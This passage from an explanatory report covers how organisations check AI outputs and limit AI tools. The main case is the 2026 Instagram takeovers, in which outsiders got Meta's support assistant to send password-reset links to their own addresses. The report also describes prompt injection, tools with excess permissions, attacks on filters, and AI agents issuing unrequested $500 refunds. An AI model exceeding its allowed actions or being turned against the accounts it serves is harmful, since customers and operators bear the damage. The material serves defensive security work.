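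After a confirmed attack, investigators can also search the closed alerts for earlier signs of the same attacker and find out why the tool or an analyst dismissed them. This search finds only misses connected to attacks that somebody eventually noticed, but the team can use each one as a real example in later tests.

### A proposal for forced reviews

Conklin and colleagues propose a system that adjusts how much an operator reviews to how busy she is. Their example is a submarine, where one sailor watches a security display for nearly a thousand connected devices in addition to other duties. The system would estimate the sailor's workload from data the vessel already records, such as its depth, its manoeuvres and the number of nearby vessels. It would then choose one of four responses to each AI analysis:

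- handle the alert automatically and log it
- ask the sailor to check the riskiest step
- ask for a review of the whole analysis
- send the case to a team on shore, if the submarine can communicate

When the sailor is busy, the system would handle more low-value alerts automatically. Conklin and colleagues recognise that sailors could get used to approving whatever the AI concludes, so they require the system to keep every automatically handled case for later audit. It must also have the sailor review some cases at intervals, even if it wouldn't otherwise have shown them.

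Nobody has yet shown that this system works. The researchers describe their central claim, that data about the surroundings can predict when people review less well, as a hypothesis. They also don't say how many forced reviews would keep the sailor alert without bringing back the workload the system is meant to reduce.

Including alert volume in the estimate of the sailor's capacity could also create a weakness, because the paper warns elsewhere that attackers may be able to influence that volume. If a flood of alerts made the system rate the sailor as overloaded, an attacker could trigger a flood to hide a real warning. A company SOC could avoid this problem by adopting the audit log and the forced reviews without the workload estimate.

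### Claims about speed and accuracy

Banstola and colleagues timed their agent on eight real alerts, each of which a researcher handled once by hand and once with the agent. They report an average time saving of about 40%, although their individual times add up to a saving of 36%. The order made a large difference:

| Order | Average time by hand | Average time with the agent | Saving with the agent |
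|---|---|---|---|
| By hand first (4 alerts) | 15 min 54 s | 6 min 56 s | 56% |
| With the agent first (4 alerts) | 10 min 24 s | 9 min 59 s | 4% |

The second attempt was easier because the researcher already knew the case. Comparing only first attempts gives a time saving of 37%, but the four alerts in one group were different from the four in the other. The researchers also tested their own tool, and faster verdicts aren't necessarily correct.

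High accuracy figures can be misleading. In the Vectra AI survey, teams said 83% of alerts were false alarms, so a tool that closed every alert would be 83% accurate. Vendors should instead report a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, and say who decided the correct answers. If the answers came from analysts' earlier verdicts, a tool that repeats the analysts' mistakes will be marked correct.

Nath and colleagues found mentions of 30 security-specific commercial tools, half of which vendors market as "AI SOC analysts". The larger studies don't show whether such tools close alerts accurately. eSentire part-funded a study of its own analysts, which didn't measure accuracy. Google's staff reported many errors by a Google model, which makes their findings more credible, but they tested summaries rather than the closing of alerts. The student study had funding from Hilti, a maker of construction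 tools with no obvious interest in the result, but it didn't test automatic closing either. In 20 of the Reddit posts, practitioners said that they or their organisations had evaluated and rejected AI tools, mainly because of poor performance and cost.

A security team can run its own test before it lets a tool close alerts. For several weeks, the tool would give a verdict on every alert while analysts worked as usual without seeing its verdicts. Senior analysts would then investigate the disagreements and a sample of the alerts that both had chosen to close. Without that sample, the team would not find attacks that both had missed.

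### Vulnerability reports from outsiders

Security teams also have to check AI outputs that they didn't ask for. Many organisations invite outsiders to report vulnerabilities (weaknesses an attacker could exploit), and some pay a reward known as a bug bounty. Someone who doesn't understand the software can use a language model to write a convincing report in minutes. The recipient can't reject the report based on how it's written, and may need hours to establish that the weakness doesn't exist.

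The maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, ended their bug bounty in January 2026 after receiving many poor reports, some written by AI. Removing the reward gives people less reason to send reports in bulk, but also gives skilled researchers less reason to look for real weaknesses.

Better AI models won't necessarily reduce the work. Suppose a team receives 20 reports a week and each takes an hour to check. If one report is genuine, the team finds one real vulnerability for 20 hours of checking. If five are genuine, the average falls to four hours per vulnerability, but checking still takes 20 hours and the team now has five vulnerabilities to fix.

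A team can shift some of the work to the sender of a vulnerability report by requiring a demonstration, such as a small file that makes the program crash. Somebody can run this safely in an isolated environment before an expert reads the report. But some real vulnerabilities are hard to demonstrate, and rejecting a report of one leaves the weakness in place. The sender may be the only person outside the team who knows about it, so the team should say why it rejected the report and let the sender reply with new evidence.

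## What do security teams control in the AI tools that the rest of the organisation uses?

Security teams also set limits on AI tools that other people use, such as the bot that answers customers. At Meta, a check that didn't work let outsiders take over thousands of Instagram accounts in spring 2026.

### The Instagram takeovers

The previous December, Meta had announced an AI support assistant for people locked out of Facebook or Instagram. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* quotes the company's promise to make account recovery "faster and simpler". Hackers asked the assistant for access to other people's accounts and gave their own email addresses, and the system sent them password reset links.

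The affected accounts included those of the Obama White House (dormant since 2017), the cosmetics chain Sephora and a senior US Space Force official. Thieves also took short usernames, which sell for high prices.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated 5 June, attributes the incident to a bug in "a separate code path". The system should have rejected any email address that didn't match the one on the account, but it didn't compare the two addresses properly. Meta wrote that the AI tool had "functioned as intended".

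The best first-hand figure, from Meta's filing in Maine, is that the company notified "at least" 20,225 people, according to this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*. But Meta told Nebraska that its count for that state was an upper bound, because some people who reset a password through the tool may have been the accounts' real owners. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* cautions that the total may include real owners too.

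*In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) reports that internal documents list a larger number, about 34,000 affected accounts, of which hackers breached 20,000 and changed the usernames of more than 3,500. Owners rarely rename an account they have just recovered, so 3,500 is a reasonable minimum for real takeovers and 20,225 is a reasonable maximum.

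The main dispute is whether the attackers could get past two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from the owner's phone. Meta says they could log in only to accounts where the owner hadn't switched it on. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reported that they bypassed it entirely. In Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked*, the software researcher Jane Manchun Wong describes losing a secondary account that had two-factor authentication switched on, after Meta had declared the problem solved.

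Some of these reports may come from owners whose passwords were changed but whose accounts the attacker never got into. That wouldn't explain Wong's case, although a single takeover could have had another cause. Meta made its claim in a formal notice to a regulator, which makes it somewhat more credible, but the company also had a reason to describe the flaw narrowly.

The dates also differ between sources. The Maine listing puts the start of the attacks at about 17 April, while Engadget, citing 404 Media, reports that people on Telegram had discussed the flaw since March. Meta says it discovered the attacks on 31 May and disabled the tool that day, but The Decoder dates an emergency fix to 29 May.

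### A helper with more rights than the person asking

A hotel receptionist can open every room. If a stranger says he has lost his key and she lets him into someone else's room, he has used her access to enter a room he had no right to enter. Engineers call this the confused-deputy problem, and the usual remedy is to make the deputy, here the receptionist, check who is asking.

David C, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that a language model is an "inherently confusable" deputy. An ordinary program can be fixed to always check whose request it is carrying out. Training can make a model less likely to follow the wrong person, but he doubts it can ever remove the risk. He therefore advises organisations to assume that an attacker could use every tool the model can use, and to drop the project if they can't accept the consequences.

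The Decoder describes the Instagram case as both a confused deputy and a prompt injection, but the second description fits less well. In Meta's version of events, the outsiders didn't have to override the assistant's instructions, because they made the kind of request it was built to handle, with the wrong email address.

Better instructions might not have helped the model, because a thief and a locked-out owner can write the same message. The owner may also have an innocent reason for using a new email address. Meta could have told the model to use only the address on file, but the model would have needed to see that address, compare it correctly and reject every excuse for an exception. Ordinary software can compare the two addresses without reading the conversation, so excuses cannot affect the result.

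Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, told Isaac and Tan that back-end checks had failed and that "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself". This is plausible, and it supports the argument for hard checks, since a model should not decide who owns an account. But it is a weak defence of the product, because Meta connected the assistant to a password system without making sure the check worked.

The case also shows that a faulty hard check can let through every attacker until somebody finds the bug. By comparison, a model that makes a mistake in one case out of 1,000 lets through one attacker in 1,000.

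### The risks that security specialists rank highest

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a widely used list of risks in software built on language models. The edition that OWASP (2026) released in August draws on expert opinion and thousands of recorded incidents. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order, shown here with examples for a shop's refund tool:

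| Rank | Risk | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | The tool follows an instruction hidden in an attachment |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | A customer sees someone else's address |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The tool can delete orders, although it only needs to read them |
| 4 | Supply chain risks | An outside component contains a hidden flaw |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Someone plants false examples in the training material |
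| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Someone floods the tool with requests and runs up the bill |
| 7 | Misinformation | The tool invents a return deadline |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | The tool reveals its internal instructions |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | A flaw in the document search gives customers internal files |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Another program runs the tool's text without checking it |

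Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection wouldn't be in OWASP's top ten if recorded incidents alone decided the ranking. OWASP says few successful attacks become public because security teams work hard to prevent them. That may be right, but a high ranking with few recorded incidents could also mean that specialists overestimate a well-known kind of attack.

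Misinformation is among the most frequent risks in the incident records but ranks only seventh on the list. A shop that spent its whole budget in the order of the list might prevent a rare attack while its AI tools still gave customers made-up deadlines every week.

Excessive agency means that a tool has more functions, permissions or independence than it needs. It rose from sixth place to third, and most of the controls below limit the damage it can cause.

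### An inventory with a named owner

A security team needs an inventory of AI tools because it can't limit a tool it doesn't know about. The inventory lists each tool, what it can read and change, which outside components it uses, and one person responsible for it. Joint guidance by six cyber security agencies describes a scenario in which an attacker took over a scheduling component. An inventory would have shown that the component still had permissions that nobody had reviewed since it started up.

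The inventory is most useful just after something goes wrong. Meta had to find out which of its other account recovery tools might have the same fault, and in its letter it promised a review across all its platforms. Meanwhile, internal documents seen by Isaac and Tan record a decision to "leave all products on" and pause one experiment with a chat for forgotten passwords. Whoever makes that decision needs to know which products share the faulty code.

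An inventory of AI tools does not by itself stop anyone from using them, and it misses tools that staff sign up for on their own. It also needs regular updating, because suppliers add AI features to software the company already uses. Staff will avoid registering a tool if they have to wait three months for approval, so a short form and a quick answer for low-risk tools make the inventory more complete.

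### Fewer tools and narrower ones

Least privilege starts with limiting the functions a model can call in other software. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, Google's guidance for app developers, recommends narrow functions over open-ended ones. For example, an attacker who controls a support bot can read the whole customer database if the bot can run any query on it, but can get only one order's status at a time if that is all the bot can look up.

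Developers can narrow the function further by having the software take the account number from the login instead of letting the model enter it. The bot then can't fetch another customer's order, whatever the user types.

This method doesn't work for account recovery, because a locked-out customer isn't logged in. A rule of thumb is that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose input it is processing. In account recovery that person is unknown, so the tool should be able to send a link to the address on file and do nothing else.

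Least privilege does not stop bad actions that stay within the limits it sets, such as the $500 refunds that nobody requested in the trials by Stettler and colleagues. It also takes more development time, because ten narrow functions are more work to build than one broad one. Customers with unusual problems will need a person more often.

### What staff may paste into a tool

Staff can disclose sensitive data even when nobody is attacking the organisation. A support worker may paste a complaint into a public chatbot to get a friendlier reply, and include the customer's name, address and medical reason for returning the product. OWASP lists this kind of accidental disclosure among the usual causes of sensitive information disclosure.

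Companies can have a policy that forbids employees from entering sensitive data into AI tools, and they can install software that checks text before it leaves the browser. The software finds data with a fixed format fairly easily. Payment card numbers, for example, end in a digit calculated from the others. Only about one random number in ten passes that test, so the software can ignore most order numbers of the same length.

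The software is worse at detecting information that has no fixed form. For example, "The woman from the bakery in Mill Lane is pregnant and wants to cancel" contains no number to detect. The software also can't monitor what someone types into a personal phone.

Strict limits on what staff can enter make an AI tool less useful. Analysts at eSentire weren't allowed to enter confidential data, so they had to ask GPT-4 about commands without describing the case they were working on. Staff who find the approved tool useless may go back to the public one, so it is better for a company to offer a tool whose supplier has agreed in a contract not to keep or reuse the text. For tasks such as improving the tone of a letter, software can replace names and addresses with placeholders before the text reaches the tool and restore them afterwards.

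### Hard checks on actions that are difficult to undo

A hard check belongs in the system that carries out the action, because a check in the chat software protects only the chat. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from the previous edition of the list, advises developers to put authorisation in downstream systems and to check every request that reaches them. If Instagram's password service had compared the addresses itself, the same check would have applied to the website, the app and the AI assistant.

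The Decoder suggests confirming a password reset through the original email address or a device the owner has already verified. Either check would have stopped an outsider without access to that email account or device. Some attackers reportedly also fooled an automated identity check with artificial video, so facial verification is a weaker safeguard than a code sent to a known phone.

These checks don't protect an owner whose mailbox the thief already controls. They also lock out honest customers who have lost access to their old email address. If 1,000 customers a day ask for help with a login and one in ten has lost that access, staff who need 15 minutes to verify each of those 100 people will spend 25 hours a day on it.

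This cost is one reason why companies automate account recovery. Meta told Isaac and Tan that its automated support had led to a 30% rise in a year in the number of users in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts. Two years earlier, state officials had complained to Meta about both takeovers and lockouts, as *41 State Attorneys General tell Meta to do better* (Dissent, 2024) reported. Stricter checks reduce takeovers but lock more users out of their own accounts.

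A waiting period is a possible compromise for people who have lost access to their old address. The software sends a warning to that address and waits three days before changing anything, so the owner has time to cancel the request. A thief succeeds only if the owner misses the warning, but a genuine customer also has to wait three days. That delay might be more acceptable for a photo-sharing service than for a bank whose customer needs to pay rent.

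### Output that another program will run or display

Ordinary software can turn an AI tool's harmless-looking reply into an attack. Suppose a customer puts web code in a message, and the AI tool copies it into a summary for a supervisor. If the page displays the summary without disabling the code, the supervisor's browser may run it with the supervisor's access rights.

OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* advises developers to treat the model like any other user, whose input could be malicious. The software converts special characters in a summary before the browser displays it, so that any code in it appears as text and doesn't run. When a database search contains the model's words, the software passes them to the database separately from the command. Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Insecure output handling* compares trusting unchecked output to giving users indirect access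 to functions they shouldn't control.

These methods are decades old and cost little. Their main drawback for users is that some formatting and links stop working. They also can't detect content that is correctly formed but wrong, such as a request to refund $1,200 to the wrong customer or a false sentence about the returns policy.

Improper output handling fell from fifth place on OWASP's 2025 list to tenth in 2026. Companies that let a model write web pages, emails or database searches still need to guard against it just as much.

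### Output filters and their error rates

Filters can check for things that fixed rules can't describe, such as a threat or a promise the company never makes. Anthropic's filter for coding agents blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the approval study. A similar review for GPT-5.6 Sol cut successful attacks by about 69% in tests by Trajectory Labs.

The second figure is probably closer to what a security team should expect from attackers who prepare. Both results concern coding agents, and a filter that detects dangerous commands may be poor at detecting a wrong refund.

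The false-alarm rate, which is missing for the 89%, matters most in daily use. If a bot sends 10,000 good replies a day and a filter wrongly blocks 1%, 100 customers get a refusal or a wait. Three such filters whose mistakes are unrelated would affect about 297.

Additional filters may also catch fewer bad replies than their individual catch rates imply. Two filters that each catch 80% of bad replies would together catch 96% if their misses were independent, but filters built on similar models tend to miss similar replies. A company should therefore test both filters together on its own conversations before paying for the second.

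David C is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. He also advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection completely. A phrase filter can still be useful for a narrow purpose, as when Aesthetify used one to keep its bot from mentioning specialist titles.

A filter on Instagram's replies would probably have flagged nothing, because a genuine customer should also see a message saying that a reset link is on its way.

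### Logs that somebody reads

David C recommends recording enough to recognise suspicious activity, which may mean recording the model's full inputs and outputs and every call to another system. To use these records, the security team has to know what normal activity looks like. For a password tool, one useful measure is the share of reset links that go to addresses the account has never used. If the hard check works, that share is zero, so a single case should trigger an alert.

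The total number of resets would have been a worse signal. If Meta's maximum of 20,225 accounts were spread evenly between 17 April and 31 May, that would be about 450 a day, which could easily go unnoticed among genuine requests on a service as large as Instagram. Meta says it discovered the attacks only at the end of that period.

Logs can't reverse an action, and they don't always show what happened. Meta could tell which passwords had been changed through the tool, but not whether the person who then logged in was the real owner or what personal information an attacker had viewed.

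Full logs are also a risk, since they contain everything customers have told the bot. A company can limit the risk by restricting who may read the logs, removing card numbers and deleting the text after a fixed period. If it deletes the text too early, though, investigators may have no record of the first weeks of an attack.

### Testing before release

A tester could have exposed the Instagram bug by requesting a reset link for her own test account, giving an address that was not on the account, and checking whether the link arrived there. Because a hard check gives the same result every time, testers can automate this test and repeat it after every software change.

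Testing the model is harder, because it may refuse a bad request ten times and then accept it. If an attack has a 1 in 200 chance of working on each attempt, a tester who tries it 20 times has about a 10% chance of seeing it succeed. An attacker who tries it 1,000 times has a chance of more than 99%. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that the model will resist a persistent attacker, and the limits outside the model have to hold when the model fails. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, makes the same assumption in OWASP's September announcement (2026), where he calls for enforceable controls on what an AI system can access, decide and do.

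The tests should also include ordinary questions, like the ones Aesthetify's bot got wrong. Customer-facing staff can supply these from real conversations. Security testers are more likely to think of a forged approval than of a customer who writes "hospital" when she means "return for medical reasons".

Testing takes time before every release, so a company that changes its bot's instructions daily will be tempted to skip it. A sensible minimum is a fixed set of a few hundred test cases that runs automatically. These tests will still miss attacks nobody has thought of. After the takeovers, one Meta employee wrote to colleagues that security testing is "a continuous process".

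### Switching the tool off

According to Meta's letter, after the company discovered the attacks, it disabled the support tool and cancelled the reset links that were still open. It then made the owners of affected accounts prove their identity and choose new passwords, and planned to notify them.

Cancelling the links mattered because switching off a tool doesn't undo what it has already sent. A shop with a faulty refund tool would similarly have to stop any payments still waiting to go out. Switching off the tool and cancelling the links can't recover a username that a thief has already sold, or keep private a message that he has already read.

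Because 31 May was a Sunday, a plan that requires three departments to meet would have left the bot running until Monday. The plan should instead name a person on duty who can switch the bot off alone. Staff will act sooner if they can turn off some functions and leave others running. For example, the security team could remove the bot's ability to change accounts but still let it answer questions about opening hours.

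When a support bot is switched off, staff have to take over its work, and a company that has cut its support staff may not have enough people. The Decoder reports that some Instagram users told 404 Media they couldn't reach a person through the normal support channels. The switch-off plan should therefore specify who will answer customers while the bot is off. The team should also practise the plan, which means accepting worse service for an hour or two.

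After the repair, someone has to retry the original attack by every route. People on Telegram claimed that Meta's first fix had removed only a button and left the underlying access in place. Android Authority couldn't confirm this, but a company should be able to refute such a claim with a test.

### Findings that have to cross between teams

Customers may notice an attack before the security team does. Suppose five customers tell a shop's support staff on the same morning that their passwords have changed without their knowledge. Each support worker helps one customer choose a new password and closes the case. The security team sees five resets that the system allowed. Only someone who knows about both the complaints and the resets can see a pattern.

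The support software can have a shared category, such as "customer did not request this change", that automatically sends every case to the security team and alerts the person on duty when three cases arrive within an hour. Some customers will have forgotten their own request, so the team will investigate a few false alarms. The arrangement fails if customers can't reach anybody to report the problem, as reportedly happened at Instagram.

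Security teams also have to keep support staff informed. If the security team blocks refunds above $200 during an investigation, it needs to tell support staff at once and explain what they may tell customers. Otherwise, staff will retry the refund or invent a technical fault to explain the delay. After the investigation, the security team can turn each confirmed case into a test that runs before the next release, and share its findings with the staff who reported the case.

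Often nobody is responsible for the bot's wording. The security team approves what the bot can access, developers maintain the software, and support managers assume that one of the two also maintains the text. At Woolworths, the bot Olive kept using lines about its family for years after a staff member wrote them. Someone assigned to maintain the text might have reviewed those lines before callers started to complain.

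OWASP lists misinformation as a security risk and recommends basing outputs on authoritative, current sources. A security team can check that a shop's chatbot retrieves the returns policy, but it can't tell whether that policy is up to date. The returns manager should therefore be responsible for what the chatbot tells customers about returns, and should test its answers whenever the policy changes. The security team can control who may edit the chatbot's instructions and record each edit.

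The two jobs need to be coordinated when somebody removes one of the bot's functions. If the security team switches off refunds but nobody edits the instructions that describe them, the bot may keep telling customers they will get refunds that it can no longer send.

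## How much checking is worth doing, and where should it go?

Most shops will have to choose which of their AI tool's replies to check. If the tool writes 10,000 replies a day and each takes three minutes to check, checking them all would take 500 hours a day, or about 70 full-time staff. A shop can choose by comparing what a check costs with what it saves on average.

### The review rule

Checking an output pays when

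*p* × *L* × *h* > *c*.

Here *p* is the chance that the output is bad, *L* is the loss the company avoids by catching it, *h* is the checker's hit rate, and *c* is the cost of the check, including false alarms, where the checker stops a good reply and keeps a customer waiting.

An invented shop uses a tool that writes 10,000 replies a day, 100 of them bad. If the shop knows nothing else about a reply, *p* is 1%. A bad reply costs £200 on average, and reviewers catch 70% of the bad replies they read. Each check takes three minutes of a reviewer's time, which costs £1.50. Reviewers also wrongly stop one good reply in 40, at a cost of £20 each time. This adds about £0.50 per check, so *c* is £2.

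A check then saves £1.40 on average (0.01 × £200 × 0.7) and costs £2. Checking all 10,000 replies would leave the shop £6,000 a day worse off than checking none.

A modest change in the numbers can reverse this. If a better screen cut the check to 90 seconds, *c* would fall to £1.25 and checking everything would just pay for itself. *The Checking Problem* (2026) similarly argues that full review pays in regulated firms where checking an output costs much less than producing it, as when a tool copies fields from a form, but not where checking costs nearly as much as making the decision.

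Gartner (2026) reports that only 27% of customers would try a chatbot again after a bad experience, so one bad reply may lead that customer to take later questions to staff.

The rule assumes that reviewers never make a reply worse. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives a version that drops this assumption and uses the chance that an output is still bad after review. If the shop's reviewers turned one good reply in 200 into a bad one, the average saving would fall from £1.40 to about 41p.

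AI reviewers can apply the rule when someone gives them the numbers. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which the instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. A full check took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, and caught every planted error, so it was worth doing when the chance of an error exceeded 4.5%. In almost every review, the AI checked either everything or nothing, and the switch between the two came near 4.5%. Organisations have to estimate these numbers themselves.

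### Checking only what a filter flags

The shop can raise *p* by having an output filter choose the replies that people read. Suppose the filter has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flags 80 of the 100 bad replies and 495 of the 9,900 good ones, 575 in all. Of these, 13.9% are bad, so each check now saves about £19.50 and still costs £2.

Reviewers who catch 70% of the 80 bad replies stop 56 and let 24 through. The filter missed another 20, so 44 bad replies reach customers. Leaving out the cost of running the filter, the shop's options compare as follows:

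| What the shop does | Replies people check | Cost of checks and false alarms | Bad replies sent | Loss from bad replies | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks nothing | 0 | £0 | 100 | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| Has people check everything | 10,000 | £20,000 | 30 | £6,000 | £26,000 |
| Lets the filter block whatever it flags | 0 | £9,900 | 20 | £4,000 | £13,900 |
| Has people check what the filter flags | 575 | £1,150 | 44 | £8,800 | £9,950 |

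The reviewers let more bad replies through than the filter would if it blocked everything it flagged. They mainly help by releasing hundreds of good replies that the filter would have blocked. If wrongly blocking a good reply cost less than about £12, the shop would save money by blocking every flagged reply without review.

A more sensitive filter isn't necessarily better. Suppose a new setting catches 90% of bad replies but also flags 15% of good ones. Reviewers would then get 1,575 replies, of which 5.7% are bad, and checking them would still pay on average. But only ten of the 1,000 additional replies, or 1%, are bad. Checking each of these additional replies again saves £1.40 on average and costs £2, so the new setting leaves the shop £600 a day worse off. The shop should therefore apply the rule to the replies that a change adds, as well as to the queue as a whole.

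### Looking for what the filter missed

The filter passed 9,425 replies, of which 20 are bad, or about one in 470. Checking a passed reply saves 30p on average, so under the rule the shop should not check them. The shop knows the number of bad replies only because this example is invented. A real shop would have to read some of the passed replies to estimate it.

If a share *p* of replies is bad, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains at least one bad reply is

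1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

A sample of 200 passed replies has only about a 35% chance of containing at least one bad reply, and a reviewer who misses three bad replies in ten has about a 26% chance of noticing one. If the shop samples 200 every day, the week's 1,400 replies have about a 95% chance of containing at least one bad reply. Reviewers should read a sample more slowly than the daily queue, because they are using it to measure the filter, and every bad reply they miss makes the filter look better than it is.

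The true error rate can be fairly high even when a sample contains no errors. If reviewers find no errors in *n* checks, the shop can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. This limit is the error rate *p* that would give a 5% chance of finding no errors, and solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives almost exactly 3/*n* when *n* is large. After 200 checks with no errors, the shop can be 95% confident only that fewer than 1.5% of the passed replies are bad, which could still mean up to 141 bad replies a day.

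Reviewers need to check about 3,000 outputs without finding an error to show that the error rate is below one in 1,000. Lonkar warns that even this is too few when the checks aren't independent, as with several invoices from one supplier. If the shop checks 200 replies about the same delayed delivery, it learns little about its other replies.

Finding a few errors doesn't establish the rate precisely either. If three of the week's 1,400 replies are bad, the best estimate is 20 bad replies a day among those the filter passed, but the result would also be consistent with anything from about 4 to 59.

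The shop can learn more from the same number of checks by sampling some subjects more heavily. Suppose 425 of the 9,425 passed replies concern refunds or safety, and these include 15 of the 20 bad ones. A random sample of 100 from this group has more than a 95% chance of containing a bad reply. If reviewers find four bad replies in that sample and none in 100 replies on other subjects, the shop has to weight the results by the size of each group. The estimate is then 4% of 425, or 17 bad replies a day. Applying the combined rate of four in 200 to all 9,425 replies would wrongly give 189.

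The sample can also show where more checking would save more than it costs. With 15 bad replies in 425, each check on this group avoids an average loss of nearly £5. Reading all 425 would cost £850 a day and avoid losses of about £2,100.

*The Checking Problem* suggests two tests that need almost no resources and can run before launch. One is to give the tool the same input three times, and the other is to look up whether the passages it cites exist. A shop could run the second test on every reply, because ordinary software can do it.

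### Two checks can miss the same errors

If two checkers make unrelated mistakes, the second should catch its usual share of what the first missed. In Anthropic's study of approval prompts, the filter missed 116 dangerous commands. Testers refused 13.6% of all the commands, so if their mistakes had been unrelated to the filter's, they should have caught about 16 of the 116, but they caught six.

Adding a person therefore raised the hit rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, rather than to the 90.5% expected if the person's and the filter's errors were independent. A gap this large is unlikely to be chance if the tests were independent of each other. Some commands probably looked harmless to both the filter and the testers. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the vendor used, and if there were only a few, one deceptive command could explain much of the overlap in what they missed.

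Whether catching six more dangerous commands is worth the work depends on what such a command can destroy. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and reading a prompt takes five seconds. At the rate in the study, people would have to read about 175,500 prompts to catch one dangerous command that the filter missed. That would take 244 hours and cost about £7,300 at the shop's wages, which is far too much to protect a draft document but may be reasonable for a company's main database. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to systems in live use.

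A second checker adds more when it uses information the first doesn't have. Suppose 15 of the 20 bad replies that the shop's filter misses contain a wrong price. Another filter that reads only the text may well miss them too, but a program that compares each price with the database would catch all 15 and raise the combined hit rate from 80% to 95%.

People can have this advantage too, like the supervisor who remembers a damaged shipment or the customer who saw the screen when she opened the box. Before adding a check, the shop should ask what information the new checker will have, then count how many of the existing filter's misses the new checker catches.

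### When nobody knows the loss

An average loss of £200 works for common mistakes but is little use for disasters. Suppose a reply could disclose customer records and cost the shop £1 million. If this happens once in 100,000 replies, a reviewer who catches 70% of these disclosures saves an average of £7 per reply, and the shop should check everything. But if it happens once in ten million, she saves only 7p per reply.

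The shop can't tell these cases apart by sampling, because it would need about 300,000 checks without an error to show that the rate is below one in 100,000. Any figure for *p* is therefore a guess, and a manager who wants to save on reviewers can choose a low one.

It's better to reduce the possible loss by giving AI tools only the access they need and capping refunds. Anthropic's filter is also designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address. A user who wants such an action has to switch the filter off or run the command themselves.

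Lonkar proposes setting a maximum rate in advance for each critical kind of error, and letting a system run unsupervised only if tests show that it stays below every limit. Without these limits, a good average can hide a dangerous weakness. For example, a bot that is polite and quick in every chat could score well overall while giving refunds to the wrong customers. Choosing the limits still involves guesswork, but they prevent high scores for politeness and speed from offsetting serious errors like these.

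### When the queue grows

The shop's 575 flagged replies take nearly 29 hours a day to review, which is about the most four reviewers can do. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses this limit as a condition that the number of outputs multiplied by the time each needs must not exceed the reviewers' available time. If a sale doubles the number of replies, the same four people will have 90 seconds for each flagged one, and their hit rate will probably fall.

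The paper cites evidence from patent offices, where some promotions reduce the time an examiner gets for each application. After such promotions, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid on average.

Suppose the rush cuts the shop's hit rate from 70% to 30%. The 1,150 flagged replies now include 160 bad ones, and reviewers who hurry through all of them stop 48. If they check a random half with their usual care, they stop 56, and they would stop more by choosing the riskiest half. The other half would have to wait or go out unchecked. Checking half the replies properly is better whenever hurrying through all of them would cut the hit rate by more than half.

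Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, show that careful reviewers might check fewer drafts even when they aren't tired. In their mathematical model, checking one draft delays every draft behind it, so each check causes more total delay when the queue is longer. Reviewers respond by skipping drafts below a certain level of risk. In one calculation, making risky drafts more common lengthened the queue and raised the risk at which a reviewer would start checking from about 11% to 33%. They suggest this could happen in customer service at peak hours, when cases are often more numerous and harder. The model hasn't been tested on real reviewers.

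Missed errors also create more work. If each of the shop's 44 bad replies leads to half an hour of complaint handling, that adds 22 hours of work a day, possibly for the same four people. In another example from the model, AI help cut the average work per task from 60 to 51 minutes. But a few missed errors took so long to repair that waiting times were longer than without AI, unless the manual team was already busy more than about 76% of the time.

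False alarms make the problem worse. About 86% of the shop's flags are wrong. Conklin and colleagues cite hospital studies in which 85% to 99.4% of alarms were invalid, and others in which frequent false alarms made staff slower to respond to real ones.

The maze studies suggest that reviewers also judge for themselves whether checking is worth the effort. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that skimming is rational when the consequences of a missed error feel remote.

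The shop should therefore measure the hit rate on busy days too, because a figure from a quiet week would overstate how well the checks work on those days.

### When somebody is looking for the gap

The review rule treats *p* as a fixed property of the tool, which is reasonable for hallucinations but not for attacks. Attackers choose their targets, so a path that was safe last month may become dangerous once people learn that nobody checks it.

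Suppose the shop reviews every refund above £500 and none below. A thief who finds this out can request 100 refunds of £499 and take £49,900. If the shop also checked a random 2% of the smaller refunds, and reviewers caught 70% of the fraudulent ones they checked, they would have about a 76% chance of catching at least one of the 100. But on average the shop would make about 70 payments before they caught the first. A limit on total refunds per account would stop the thief sooner, unless he had many accounts, so the shop needs both the limit and the random checks.

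Organisations can also learn little about attackers from rates measured on ordinary customers. Anthropic had a safety company, Apollo Research, construct attacks on its filter, then strengthened the filter and had Apollo test it again, partly with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate across the seen and unseen attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that the 7% shouldn't be read as the miss rate on real traffic, since the attacks were designed to find weaknesses.

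On the unseen attacks, the stronger filter caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. So a security team has to repeat the old tests after every improvement, as well as add new ones.

### How much organisations review

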